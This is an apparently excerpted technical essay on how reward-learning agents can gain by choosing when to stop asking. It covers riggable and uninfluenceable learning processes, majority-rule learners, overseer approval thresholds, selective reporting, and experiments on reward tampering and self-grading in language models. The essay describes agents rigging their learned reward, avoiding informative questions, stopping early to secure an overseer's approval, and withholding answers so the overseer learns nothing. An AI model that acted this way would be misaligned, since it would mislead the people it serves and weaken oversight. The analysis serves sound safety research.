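Another approach is to minimise *maximum regret*, the most that a decision could lose compared with the best one. The agent then needs no prior, but it still needs a common scale. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, compare ways of reducing maximum regret with as few questions as possible. With payoffs of 10 for easy and 1 for hard, pursuing easy risks losing 1 and pursuing hard risks losing 10, so the agent chooses easy. Noisy answers don't rule out either loss, so the agent would still choose easy after nine answers of "hard".

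## Does stopping early pay an agent judged by the reward it ends up learning?

Stopping early can raise an agent's score, depending on how the agent turns answers into a reward function. An agent that keeps an exact posterior gains nothing from it, but one that adopts whichever goal is ahead when it stops asking can nearly double its score with people who want the hard goal.

Armstrong and colleagues study agents that learn a reward function and pursue it during the same run. Developers more often keep these stages separate. When the stages overlap, the person's answers affect the agent's score, so the agent has a reason to steer what it learns.

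### How the agent keeps score

In their model, the agent takes a fixed number of actions, and each action brings one observation. The complete record is a *history*, written *h*, and the learning process ρ turns it into a probability for each candidate reward function *R*. The agent then chooses the policy π with the highest value:

$$V(\pi)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R(h)$$

The agent scores its whole run, including what it did before it had learned anything, by the reward function it has at the end. This score is its *nominal* reward. Its *true* reward is the run's score under what the person really wants. What the person wants affects the nominal reward only through their answers to the agent's questions.

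Every history in the model has the same length, so we can represent stopping early by adding an action that asks nothing and brings a blank observation. In the running example, each history then has nine turns for questions and one for the work, and an agent that stops after a first "easy" has a record of one E followed by eight blanks. This makes the stopping rule part of the policy, so the general results about policies apply to it.

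### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable

The child choosing between banker (worth 10) and doctor (worth 1) takes only one action, asking either the mother or the father. Either parent's answer settles the choice.

Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can then choose the career by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process *riggable*, because the agent's behaviour changes the reward function it can expect to learn.

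To make this precise, they average reward functions as if they were numbers. An even mix of banker and doctor, for example, pays 5.5. Let

$$e_\rho(h)=\sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R$$

be the average reward function after a complete history *h*. The process is *unriggable* if, from every partial history *g*, the expected average

$$\sum_h P(h\mid g,\pi)\,e_\rho(h)$$

is the same for every policy π.

Now suppose each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other. The two careers are then equally likely whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's career still depends on whom it asks, so the child isn't discovering a fact that was there all along.

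A process is *uninfluenceable* if there is such a fact. Let μ be an environment, meaning a full account of how the world would respond to anything the agent might do. There must be a fixed rule η that links environments to reward functions, so that

$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid \eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

The last factor is the agent's ordinary Bayesian belief about which environment it is in. If the parents always agree, the child's process fits this formula, because asking either one reveals the career they both have in mind.

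Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, since an agent can't expect to push its own beliefs about the environment in a chosen direction. Armstrong and colleagues prove a near converse, that for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history, though perhaps with a different set of environments. The forum post *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* illustrates this with a ghost that has a fixed opinion about the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. The child hears each answer as often as it would from two independent parents, but is now learning about a single opinion.

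The same post warns that an unriggable process can easily become riggable unless it is also uninfluenceable. Suppose the child reads the parents' diaries and assigns a probability of 0.4 to "mother banker, father doctor", 0.1 to the reverse, and 0.25 to each of the two cases where the parents agree. The mother will then say "banker" with probability 0.65 and the father with probability 0.35. Asking the mother has a nominal value of 6.85, compared with 4.15 for asking the father, so the child now has a reason to ask the mother. The ghost's diary would not create this gap, because it would change the forecast for both parents equally.

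In an unriggable process, the expected reward function before any action equals its average after that action. The expected reward function is therefore a martingale, like the posterior. The optional stopping theorem applies to it because every history has a fixed length.

### A learner that reports its posterior

If the learning process in the running example outputs the exact posterior, it is uninfluenceable, because what the person wants is part of the environment and η picks out the corresponding reward function. The final weight on "easy" therefore averages 0.5 under every stopping rule, including the suspect policy.

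That alone doesn't prove that the agent has no reason to stop early, since its score also depends on the work it does. But for an exact posterior, the probability of a history times the probability of *R* given that history equals the prior probability of *R* times the probability of the history given *R*. We can substitute this into the value formula:

$$V(\pi)=\sum_R P(R)\sum_h P(h\mid R,\pi)\,R(h)$$

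On average, an agent scores the same under the reward it ends up learning (the nominal reward) as under what the person really wants (the true reward). The result for the assistance game therefore holds here too, and no stopping rule does better than asking all nine questions.

The result assumes that the agent plans with the same probabilities that the learning process uses. The agent that could tell beginners from experts violates this assumption, because its reward model couldn't tell them apart. The process is riggable for that agent, even though the reward model applied Bayes' rule correctly.

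### A learner that follows the majority

A *majority-rule learner* adopts whichever candidate has more answers in its favour when the questions stop. An agent that must always ask nine questions has no control over the result, but one that may stop early can use the suspect policy. The table shows the results for people who want the hard goal and for the whole population, which is split evenly between the two goals. The agent always succeeds at the goal it adopts.

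| | Want hard, nine questions | Want hard, suspect policy | Everyone, nine questions | Everyone, suspect policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent adopts easy | 26.7% | 58.8% | 50.0% | 73.5% |
| Agent adopts what the person wants | 73.3% | 41.2% | 73.3% | 64.7% |
| Average nominal reward | 3.4 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| Average true reward | 0.73 | 0.41 | 4.03 | 4.62 |

When people want "hard", the suspect policy raises the agent's nominal reward from 3.4 to 6.3 (0.588 × 10 + 0.412 × 1), but the chance that the agent learns what they want falls from 73 to 41 per cent.

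The agent gains from stopping early because the majority rule rounds the posterior. When the agent stops with "easy" one answer ahead, the posterior for "easy" is 0.6, but the rule treats it as 1. Over all runs, the posterior still averages 0.5, while the rounded value averages 0.735. If the first answer is "easy", the agent can stop and be certain of adopting "easy", whereas if it asked the other eight questions, "easy" would end with a majority only 66 per cent of the time.

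No other stopping rule finishes with "easy" ahead more often, because any run that ends that way must have had "easy" ahead by one at some point, and the suspect policy stops the first time this happens. Even if the answers were uninformative, with the person tossing a fair coin for each one, the suspect policy would still finish with "easy" ahead 75 per cent of the time.

Even if the answers were more accurate, with nine in ten right, the suspect policy would lead the agent to adopt easy for 11 per cent of the people who want hard, mostly because a single wrong answer at the start is enough. Asking nine questions would reduce that to about 0.1 per cent.

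The bottom right of the table shows that the suspect policy *raises* the average true reward. More of the people who want easy get it, and the example counts their success ten times as much. If everyone's success counted equally, the suspect policy would do worse than asking all nine questions. The agent would still behave the same way, because true reward isn't part of its score. Asking questions carries no penalty here, so even the smallest advantage for easy would be enough to produce this behavior.

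The small extra ability to choose when to stop has made a harmless process riggable. *Rigging is a form of wireheading*, a 2018 post, makes the same point with a bot that earns a reward for admitting users who know a password. If the bot can only send a fixed message asking for the password, it learns whether each user knows it. If it can send any message, its best policy is to tell everyone the password and then let them in. The majority-rule agent's rigging is less blatant because it can't change anyone's answer and can only choose when to stop asking.

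Requiring near certainty doesn't remove the incentive to stop early if the agent then treats near certainty as certainty. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the 2020 paper, describes an AI that is trying to find out whether people prefer cake or death. It can ask two guards, one of whom always lies, and it will accept a guard's answer once it is 99 per cent sure that guard is honest. Suppose it is 98 per cent sure of the red guard and expects him to say "cake", but death would be much easier to deliver. Its best policy may be to leave and never investigate further, because one more piece of evidence could commit it to cake.

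### Agents that ask pointless questions, or none

Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example in a simulated four-by-three grid. Reaching the money to the north gives the agent 10 under the banker reward function, and reaching the stethoscope to the south gives it 1 under the doctor reward function. The agent loses 0.1 every turn. The father is one square away, and the mother is two squares away in the opposite direction. The first parent the agent reaches determines its reward function. If it asks neither, it keeps an equal mix of the two reward functions.

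They trained the agents with Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. To judge the results, they assumed that the mother is always right. A comparison agent's learning process depended only on what the mother would say if asked. The table gives the value of each agent's best policy.

| What the parents would say | What the riggable or influenceable agent does | Nominal reward | True reward | Comparison agent's reward |
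|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either, independently | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

The agent knows when both parents would say "doctor", but its learning process doesn't use that knowledge until a parent speaks. If the agent avoids both parents, it keeps the even mix, under which taking the money is worth 4.9 (half of 10, minus 0.1 for the move). If it asked the father and obeyed, it would get only 0.7. So it stops before the first question, and its true reward is −0.1, because money is worth nothing to a doctor. A learner with an exact posterior would gain nothing by avoiding the parents, since it would already give "doctor" a probability of 1.

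The same fault makes the agent in the top row ask a pointless question. It knows that the mother will say "banker", but it can't count the full banker reward until she does, so it walks over to ask her, which lowers its reward by 0.4.

The bottom row shows the case of independent parents. The process is unriggable, so the agent can't favour banker by choosing whom to ask, but it asks the father because he is nearer, which saves 0.2. When the parents disagree, the agent pursues the wrong career and gets −0.3. This happens half the time, which lowers the average true reward to 2.45. In a fourth experiment the parents always agreed, and both agents earned 5.2.

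Anyone could calculate the numbers by hand from the set-up. The training adds evidence that ordinary trial and error finds these policies without a programmer building in an aversion to asking questions. However, the world had only 36 states, counting both the agent's position and its current reward function. The researchers also supplied the rule that turned answers into rewards, so the experiments don't show how often a trained system would acquire such a rule by itself.

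### Giving up reward under every candidate

A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse than another under every goal it might have. The child in the earlier example knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". If asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father.

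We can do the same with stopping. Suppose the majority-rule agent loses 1 point, under both rewards, if it stops before the ninth question. After a first "easy" it can stop and score 9. If it asks the other eight questions, it avoids the penalty, but the result is uncertain, so its expected score is 0.658 × 10 + 0.342 × 1 = 6.9. It therefore stops early, even though the penalty lowers the value of whatever it does next under both rewards.

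Armstrong and colleagues say that one policy *sacrifices reward with certainty* to another if, from some point on, every possible outcome of the other is better under every reward function the process might learn. They prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this. They also prove that for every riggable process, some change to the payoffs of the candidate reward functions would make the best policy do it.

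The proof constructs such a change. If a process is riggable, there is a point at which two actions, *a* and *b*, lead to different expected reward functions. Call these *A* and *B*, and give them the following payoffs:

| | Payoff under *A* | Payoff under *B* |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes *a* | 1 | −1 |
| Agent takes *b* | 2 | 0 |

Action *b* is better by one point under both reward functions. But the agent expects to end up with *A* and score 1 if it takes *a*, and to end up with *B* and score 0 if it takes *b*, so it takes *a*.

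The theorem doesn't imply that every riggable agent wastes reward in this way. With the running example's original payoffs, stopping has no penalty, and the suspect policy doesn't sacrifice reward with certainty.

*Reward function learning*, an earlier post on the same ideas, describes a robot that can set its own goal and cooks two pizzas before walking to the lever that sets the goal to cooking. The walk only makes the earlier cooking count. Similarly, a reward learner that worked between questions could finish the easy job first, then keep asking until the answers favored "easy".

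### Unriggable is not the same as safe

Armstrong and colleagues use a chess example to show how an agent can exploit an unriggable process. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and normally it gets a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it may choose to reverse the reward, so that it gets 1 if the other side wins. Whether or not it does, there is an even chance that it ends up rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But losing is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the reward and loses on purpose.

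If the learning process is unriggable, the agent can't change how often it ends up with each reward function, but it can still arrange to get each one in the situations where it is easiest to satisfy. An uninfluenceable process rules this out, because the reward function then depends only on facts that the agent's choices don't affect.

An uninfluenceable learner can still base its reward on the wrong facts. *Reward function learning* describes a robot that can ask either an adult or an infant, and the infant answers at random. The rules "do what the adult wants", "do what the infant says" and "do the opposite of what the adult wants" are all uninfluenceable, as is a learner that never updates.

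A commenter on *learning and manipulating learning* thinks the mathematical approach is "most likely a dead end". The commenter imagines a candidate reward function that counts how often the teacher smiles, and a learning process that assumes the agent can't change this candidate's probability. The process is unriggable, yet the agent has a strong incentive to drug the teacher into smiling. This is a fair warning about the word "uninfluenceable", which could suggest that the agent will leave people alone. The definition covers only how the agent acquires its reward function, and the harm in this example comes from how the agent pursues that function.

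Preventing rigging also has a practical drawback. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so developers would have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". *Reward function learning* suggests that a little rigging might be worth accepting for other benefits.

### Do trained systems resemble this agent?

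The agent in the 2020 paper knows its own learning process and the probability of every answer. Language models lack this knowledge, but developers train them on human judgements of the models' output. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested whether a model could distort the reward it learns this way. They trained a model to give good answers that mentioned "AI" and poor answers that didn't. Another model, GPT-4.1, then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41 per cent of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned "AI", and in 0.12 per cent only the rejected one did. After further training on these preferences, the share of answers mentioning "AI" rose from 19 to 100 per cent.

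When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the keyword "AI" 79 per cent of the time. As with the suspect policy, each judgement was genuine, but the model's behaviour determined which judgements were recorded.

Some of the increase occurred because good answers contained the keyword, so even a reward model with no bias towards it would score them higher. Hahm and colleagues therefore also used a reward learned from the distorted preferences to train ordinary models, in which the keyword wasn't linked to quality. The keyword rate rose from 10.0 to 21.4 per cent in one and from 11.0 to 15.0 per cent in the other. This is better evidence that the learned reward had changed, though the effect is much smaller. They created the original link between keyword and quality deliberately, and leave open whether one would arise in normal training.

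Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, had small models grade their own work and, in one condition, used the grade as the reward, which gave the models a more direct way to control it. On a summarising task, one model's reward climbed to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an external grader, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. When the model graded itself, it overrated its summaries by 0.92 if the grade counted as reward and by 0.55 if it didn't. So the incentive explains part of the inflation on this task, and the rest looks like overconfidence.

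The two experiments show that training can lead a model to exploit a reward that depends on its own behaviour, even when no one gives it an explicit plan to do so. But neither experiment uses the definitions of riggable and uninfluenceable or lets a model choose when to stop asking.

Other recent work questions whether the wish being learned is fixed. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes research on recommender systems that have an incentive to move users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, and a 2024 model, the Dynamic Reward MDP, in which the AI's actions can change what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) starts from the same concern and proposes restricting which policies an agent may use while it pursues its estimate of a person's well-being. If nine questions can change the person's mind, a designer has to decide whether the original or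 the final wish counts before defining an uninfluenceable process.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) uses the assistance game, which removes the gap between nominal and true reward for a single assistant. The problem can return with several assistants, because one AI may have an incentive to manipulate the person to influence the reward another AI learns (*On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*).

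## Does stopping early pay an agent that needs an overseer to be confident enough?

If an overseer approves the easy goal once the goal's posterior probability reaches a threshold, the agent has a reason to stop asking at that point. With a threshold of 0.6 and no limit on questions, the agent in the running example gets approval in five out of six runs, although only half of the people want the easy goal. This happens even though the agent and the overseer see the same answers and both apply Bayes' rule correctly.

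Brocas and Carrillo described this kind of influence in 2005 and published a version of the work in 2007 as *Influence through ignorance*.

### Influence without secrets

In their model, a *leader* decides when to stop gathering free public evidence about which of two states the world is in. As in the running example, every signal is right with the same probability. When the leader stops, a *decision-maker* chooses the action that is best for herself, given the posterior they share. The leader prefers one action whichever state is true.

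Economists usually attribute this kind of influence to private information, but this leader has none, and his stopping rule is noninformative. Brocas and Carrillo compare him to a president who can choose the election date and calls a vote after a popular measure, or a newspaper that brings its reporters home once events abroad have supported its view.

In this setting, the leader is the reward-learning agent, the decision-maker is the overseer, and the signals are the person's answers. Suppose the agent gets 10 if the overseer approves the easy goal and 0 if the overseer refuses. Once the posterior reaches the threshold, another answer can only put approval at risk. Below the threshold, asking can't leave the agent worse off. Its best rule is therefore to keep asking until the posterior reaches the threshold, then stop. With a threshold of 0.6, this is the suspect policy. If the prior is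 already at the threshold, the agent asks nothing.

Brocas and Carrillo also give the decision-maker a cautious middle option. Suppose the overseer allows a limited trial of the easy goal when the posterior is at least 0.4 but below 0.6. After a first answer of "hard", the posterior is 0.4. If the agent continues, it reaches 0.6 in two runs out of three, so continuing is worth 6.67 on average. If the trial is worth more than that to the agent, it should stop and take the trial. It then asks exactly one question, whatever the answer.

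### How often does the agent reach the threshold?

Suppose the agent starts at a probability *p* for easy and stops at either a higher posterior *p*ᴴ or a lower one *p*ᴸ. Let *q* be the chance that it reaches the higher one first. The posterior is a martingale, so its average at the end must equal *p*:

$$q\,p_H+(1-q)\,p_L=p, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad q=\frac{p-p_L}{p_H-p_L}$$

The same calculation applied to the gambler who stopped at £1 up or £9 down. Calibration then gives the chance when easy is false, as it did for the general bound:

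$$P(\text{reach } p_H \text{ first}\mid\text{easy is false})=\frac{p-p_L}{p_H-p_L}\times\frac{1-p_H}{1-p}$$

These formulas are Brocas and Carrillo's first lemma, which they proved by a longer route. An agent that never gives up has a lower stopping point of 0. If the overseer's threshold is *a*, the formulas become

$$P(\text{approval})=\frac{p}{a}, \qquad P(\text{approval}\mid\text{easy is false})=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-a}{a}$$

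These probabilities equal the general upper bounds on the chance of reaching a target posterior, so no agent could do better. In the running example, with a threshold of 0.6, they are 5/6 and 2/3. They would be 1/2 and 0 if the overseer knew what each person wanted.

The accuracy of the signals doesn't appear in either formula. More accurate signals are more often right, but a wrong one moves the posterior further, and the two effects cancel. This depends on treating the lead as a number that can take any value, which Brocas and Carrillo call "a strong mathematical abuse", so that the posterior always lands exactly on the threshold. That is a good approximation if each signal carries very little information.

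The running example doesn't need the assumption at a threshold of 0.6. But if nine answers in ten were right, the first "easy" would raise the posterior to 0.9, well past the threshold, and the chance of wrong approval would be 1/9 instead of 2/3.

Raising the threshold to 0.95 reduces the chance of wrong approval to about 5 per cent, according to the formula. If answers are 60 per cent accurate, the agent needs a lead of eight, which puts the posterior at 0.96 and the actual chance of wrong approval at 3.9 per cent.

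### Why the overseer loses without being deceived

Suppose that approving the easy goal gains the overseer 2 if the person wants it and loses her 3 if not, while refusing is worth 0. At a posterior of 0.6 she expects

$$0.6\times2-0.4\times3=0$$

from approving, so this is the lowest posterior at which she has no reason to refuse.

If the agent asks nothing, the overseer refuses and gets 0. If she could learn what each person wants, she would approve half the time, always correctly, and gain 1 on average. Under the agent's best rule, she approves in five runs out of six, but always at a posterior of exactly 0.6, where approving gains her nothing on average, so she does no better than she would without any evidence.

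The overseer's beliefs are calibrated throughout, and even if she knows exactly what the agent is doing, refusing wouldn't make her better off. But when the agent stops early, she misses the evidence from the remaining questions. If the agent always asked nine questions, she would approve whenever "easy" had a majority and gain 0.33 on average.

Brocas and Carrillo show that the leader keeps some of this advantage even if the decision-maker can get more evidence herself, as long as she has to pay for it.

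### Where should the overseer set the threshold?

An overseer does better if she can commit in advance to a stricter threshold. In the table, the agent may ask up to nine questions and stops as soon as it reaches the lead she requires.

| Lead demanded (posterior) | Approved when the person wants easy | Approved when the person wants hard | Overseer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.60) | 88% | 59% | 0.00 |
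| 2 (0.69) | 71% | 31% | 0.24 |
| 3 (0.77) | 57% | 17% | 0.32 |
| 4 (0.84) | 36% | 7% | 0.25 |
| 5 (0.88) | 26% | 3% | 0.21 |
| 8 (0.96) | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.02 |

If she demands a lead of three, she gains almost as much as she would from nine compulsory questions. A threshold of 0.95 is a poor choice here because even people who want the easy goal rarely give eight "easy" answers in a row. With unlimited free questions, 0.95 would be a good threshold, and she would gain 0.94.

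But the agent must believe that the overseer will keep to her threshold. If it stops asking at a lead of two and won't resume, she expects to gain 0.46 by approving and nothing by refusing, so an agent that expects her to give in will stop early.

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) studies this problem in drug regulation, with evidence that arrives continuously. If a company can make a single take-it-or-leave-it request, it stops at the lowest posterior the regulator will accept. A regulator who can send the company back for more evidence requires a higher posterior. If evidence is free and delay does no harm, a regulator who can commit in advance gets full information and makes no mistakes.

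Research costs money, though, and a high threshold makes the company give up sooner. A regulator who can commit to a threshold in advance therefore sets it lower than one who can only keep asking for more research, but still above the lowest she would accept. Henry and Ottaviani find that if research is expensive enough, the company and the regulator together do best when the company decides when to stop. So the overseer's loss in the running example does not show that strict approval is better in general.

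A threshold on the posterior also doesn't guarantee a particular error rate. If the prior for easy is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the formula gives a wrong approval rate of 21 per cent at a threshold of 0.95 when easy is false. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) bases approval on the strength of the evidence alone. Its regulator gives each trial a score that averages at most 1 if the product is not good enough, and multiplies the scores together. The likelihood ratio is one such score, and requiring a combined score of 20 again limits wrong approvals to 5 per cent.

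In *Designing Persuasive Experiments* (Adusumilli and Vemulapati, 2026), the regulator sets a minimum for expected social welfare and lets the experimenter choose any design that meets it. If the overseer in the running example required an average gain of at least 0.3, she would reject a plan to stop at 0.6 but accept one to stop at a lead of three. The regulator doesn't need to know the experimenter's preferences or costs. In a numerical study based on past clinical trials, this method needed over 48 per cent fewer participants on average than classical designs that achieved the same welfare.

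### Which agents gain from choosing when to stop?

In Brocas and Carrillo's model, the leader can gain by choosing when to stop only if the leader's payoff is not linear in the posterior. Suppose a committee's probability of hiring a candidate rises linearly with the posterior probability that he is good. The chair then gains nothing by controlling the debate, because the average posterior, and therefore the average payoff, is the same under every stopping rule.

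A nonlinear payoff is necessary for an agent to gain by stopping early, but it is not sufficient. An agent in an assistance game has a V-shaped payoff and never gains by stopping early when questions are free. We can tell which agents do gain by plotting the agent's payoff against the posterior at which it stops, then joining the two ends of the graph with a straight line. The line's height at the prior is the agent's average payoff with full evidence. If the graph rises above the line anywhere, a suitable stopping rule does better than full evidence, at least when evidence comes in small steps.

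| What the agent is paid for | Payoff at posterior *p* for easy | Gains by stopping early? |
|---|---|---|
| The posterior for easy itself | *p* | No, every rule gives the same average |
| Doing what the person wants, with equal stakes | the larger of *p* and 1 − *p* | No |
| The goal adopted by majority rule | 1 below one half, 10 above it | Yes |
| Approval at a threshold of 0.6 | 0 below 0.6, 10 from there on | Yes |

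For the agent that needs approval, the line rises from 0 to 10 and reaches 6 at a posterior of 0.6, where the payoff is already 10. The majority-rule learner gains for the same reason, because its payoff jumps when "easy" takes the lead. An overseer with a threshold of 0.6 approves the easy goal in exactly the runs where that learner would adopt it.

In *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, Iqbal and Rainforth (2026) prove a related result for experimenters whose data somebody else will act on. When that person's action depends only on the posterior, more informative data never hurts the experimenter on average if and only if the experimenter's expected payoff is convex in the posterior. (They state the result in terms of losses, so their condition is concavity.) A threshold breaks this condition because the payoff jumps and then stays flat.

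They also note that uncertainty about which rule the decision-maker will use can smooth out such jumps. An overseer could use this by drawing a secret threshold at random. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the agent's chance of approval equals the posterior, so it can't gain by stopping early. But the overseer then approves many doubtful cases, and even with nine questions she gains only 0.10 on average. If she instead draws the threshold from between 0.6 and 1, the agent's payoff is convex in the posterior, so it never does worse by asking all nine questions. She then gains 0.21, which is still less than she gets by openly demanding a lead of three, and she must again keep to whatever threshold she draws.

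The result in the linear case also depends on the overseer using Bayes' rule. Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, consider people who move only part of the way from their old belief to the correct new one. Suppose the overseer moves halfway, so a first "easy" takes her from 0.5 to 0.55 when the correct posterior is 0.6. The agent then expects further answers to raise her belief, because "easy" is more likely than she thinks. After a first "hard", it expects them to lower her belief. An agent whose reward is proportional to her belief should therefore keep asking after good news and stop after bad news, which is the opposite of the suspect policy. The gain is small here, about 0.001 from one more question after a first "easy".

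### Costs, noise and hidden answers

An agent that loses something with each question will give up if the answers go far enough against it. Suppose approval at 0.6 is worth 10, each question subtracts 0.5, and there is no limit on questions. The agent does best to give up when "hard" leads by three, which lowers its chance of approval from 83 to 73 per cent. If each question subtracts 1, it does best to give up when "hard" leads by two, and the chance falls to 66 per cent. The overseer gains nothing when the agent gives up sooner, because the agent still stops at 0.6 whenever it succeeds.

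*Best Garbling is No Garbling* (Urgun and Whitmeyer, 2025) studies a sender who can add noise to the evidence as well as choose when to stop. If delay makes the sender worse off, the sender never adds noise, because noise makes the receiver's belief take longer to reach the threshold. The sender's best plan is to show all the evidence and stop when the belief reaches either the threshold or a single lower level at which continuing is no longer worthwhile. An agent that shows an overseer all the evidence may therefore still be steering her by choosing when to stop.

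Hiding unfavourable answers may not help the agent either. Brocas and Carrillo consider a leader who gathers evidence privately and can withhold it but not falsify it. A decision-maker who knows what the leader wants will assume that any missing evidence is unfavourable to the leader. The leader therefore uses the same stopping rule and gets the same payoff as when the evidence is public.

This changes if the decision-maker doesn't know how much evidence the leader could have gathered. In Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, the leader runs one public experiment and may then run more in private. If the decision-maker is uncertain enough about how many, her suspicion can leave the leader worse off than if he could promise to stop after the public one. The outcome depends on what she infers when he reports no private results. Arieli and Stewart (2025),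 in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, find general conditions under which a leader who gathers evidence privately still does as well as one who can commit.

Selective reporting is more dangerous when the overseer requires a report every round, because the agent can keep reporting without giving her any information. Suppose the agent hears two answers per round and must pass on exactly one. If the person wants easy, at least one answer is "easy" in 84 per cent of rounds, and both answers are "easy" in 36 per cent. If the person wants hard, at least one is "easy" in 64 per cent of rounds, and both are in 16 per cent. An agent that knows what the person wants can therefore report "easy" half the time in either case, and the overseer learns nothing from the reports.

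Bird and Frug (2026), in *Keeping in the Dark with Hard Evidence*, show how such an agent can report favourable answers until the overseer's belief passes her threshold, and then stop it from changing. An agent that doesn't know the truth at the start can learn enough from the answers it withholds to prevent the overseer from learning more. With 60 per cent accuracy and even prior odds, seven rounds are enough for this. By their condition, the agent can no longer keep the belief fixed once answers are more than about 71 per cent accurate, and the overseer eventually learns the truth whatever the agent reports.

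## How do language models update on answers, and when do they stop asking?

The mathematics of optional stopping assumes that an agent's prior, model of the answers and stopping rule are all specified exactly. For a language model they aren't, so researchers have to infer its probabilities from what it writes, or from the chance it gives each possible next word, and its stopping rule from when it stops asking. They have measured both, but mostly in separate experiments.

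### Do a model's beliefs move as a Bayesian's would?

A Bayesian can't expect their own probability to rise or fall on average. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a test. Six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, reasoned step by step about forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o then read the reasoning and scored the strength of the belief at each stage from 0 to 1. The researchers fitted a straight line to the scores:

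$$\text{change in belief}=\beta_0+\beta_1\times\text{belief before the change}$$

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score, which should be zero for a Bayesian. A positive slope means a model's updates tend to favour what it already believed, which the researchers call *belief entrenchment*.

The slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and topic. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. With a slope of 0.1, a model that starts at 0.8 gains 3 percentage points more in one step than one that starts at 0.5. Set-ups with steeper slopes made worse forecasts. When two copies of a model debated a forecast instead, none of the slopes differed significantly from zero.

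Random errors in GPT-4o's scores can't easily explain the positive slopes. If a first score is too high by accident, the next change tends to look too low, which pushes the slope down. But a model could still produce a positive slope without changing its mind, if it hedges in its opening lines and states its view more firmly later. The models also received no answers from anybody during the exercise. He et al. leave it to future work to test how models respond to new evidence from outside.

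Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, avoided the need for a judge by calculating the exact probability that a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave each option in a multiple-choice question. The model answered the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. Its own answers tell it nothing new about the question, so these probabilities should stay level on average. Instead they drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The drift shrank when the prompt began with a few answers that the model had given independently, and it shrank further when the researchers trained the model to match its own later probabilities. They found the same pattern in another small model, OLMo-3-7B.

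Settled probabilities can still be poor. On a set of common-sense questions, the long runs without starter answers led to the right option 50 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent when Llama answered once in the ordinary way. Kim and colleagues point out that probabilities can form a martingale, as a Bayesian's must, and still be badly calibrated.

Neither experiment had a correct posterior to compare with. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, built one with an invented science called ProteinWorld. A model sees the prior, the rules that link each of eight fictional protein classes to the results of six possible experiments, and the results so far. It then reports the probability that a protein belongs to each class. They also had models play Twenty Questions about animals, and checked whether a model's probabilities agreed with its own estimates of how likely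 each answer was.

Without step-by-step reasoning, all five models tested did badly at both tasks. By the end, the probability they gave the truth was more than 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments. Three of the models, from the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 families, could also reason before answering, which closed most of the gap. In the simple version of ProteinWorld, their posteriors were almost exact, and the remaining errors were in arithmetic. In Twenty Questions, the best one stayed mostly consistent for about ten questions.

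In a harder version, no formula gives the posterior, so a model has to estimate it by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but did poorly when it could not run a simulation. Models that could not run one sometimes made up the output. Once Gemini could run Python code, it nearly matched the ideal Bayesian.

The running example is much easier than ProteinWorld because the posterior depends only on the lead, so a current model that reasons should have no trouble calculating it. But Filbry and colleagues gave their models the prior and the probability of every result, and a model questioning a real person is given neither. Linlu Qiu and colleagues studied the case closest to reward learning and found that, over several rounds, language models didn't update their beliefs about a user's preferences as a Bayesian would.

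A model's probabilities may also be inconsistent between conversations. Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of related events, such as a film scoring at least 95 per cent on a review site. When they asked about each event in a separate chat, the probabilities contradicted one another in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and rule of probability they checked. When they asked within a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10 per cent of scenarios and a Gemma 4 model in only one of 30. A reward learner that questions somebody over several days should therefore store its probabilities and reuse them.

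### What could an agent gain from a predictable drift?

An agent whose payoff is its posterior gains nothing by choosing when to stop asking if its beliefs form a martingale, but it can gain if they drift predictably.

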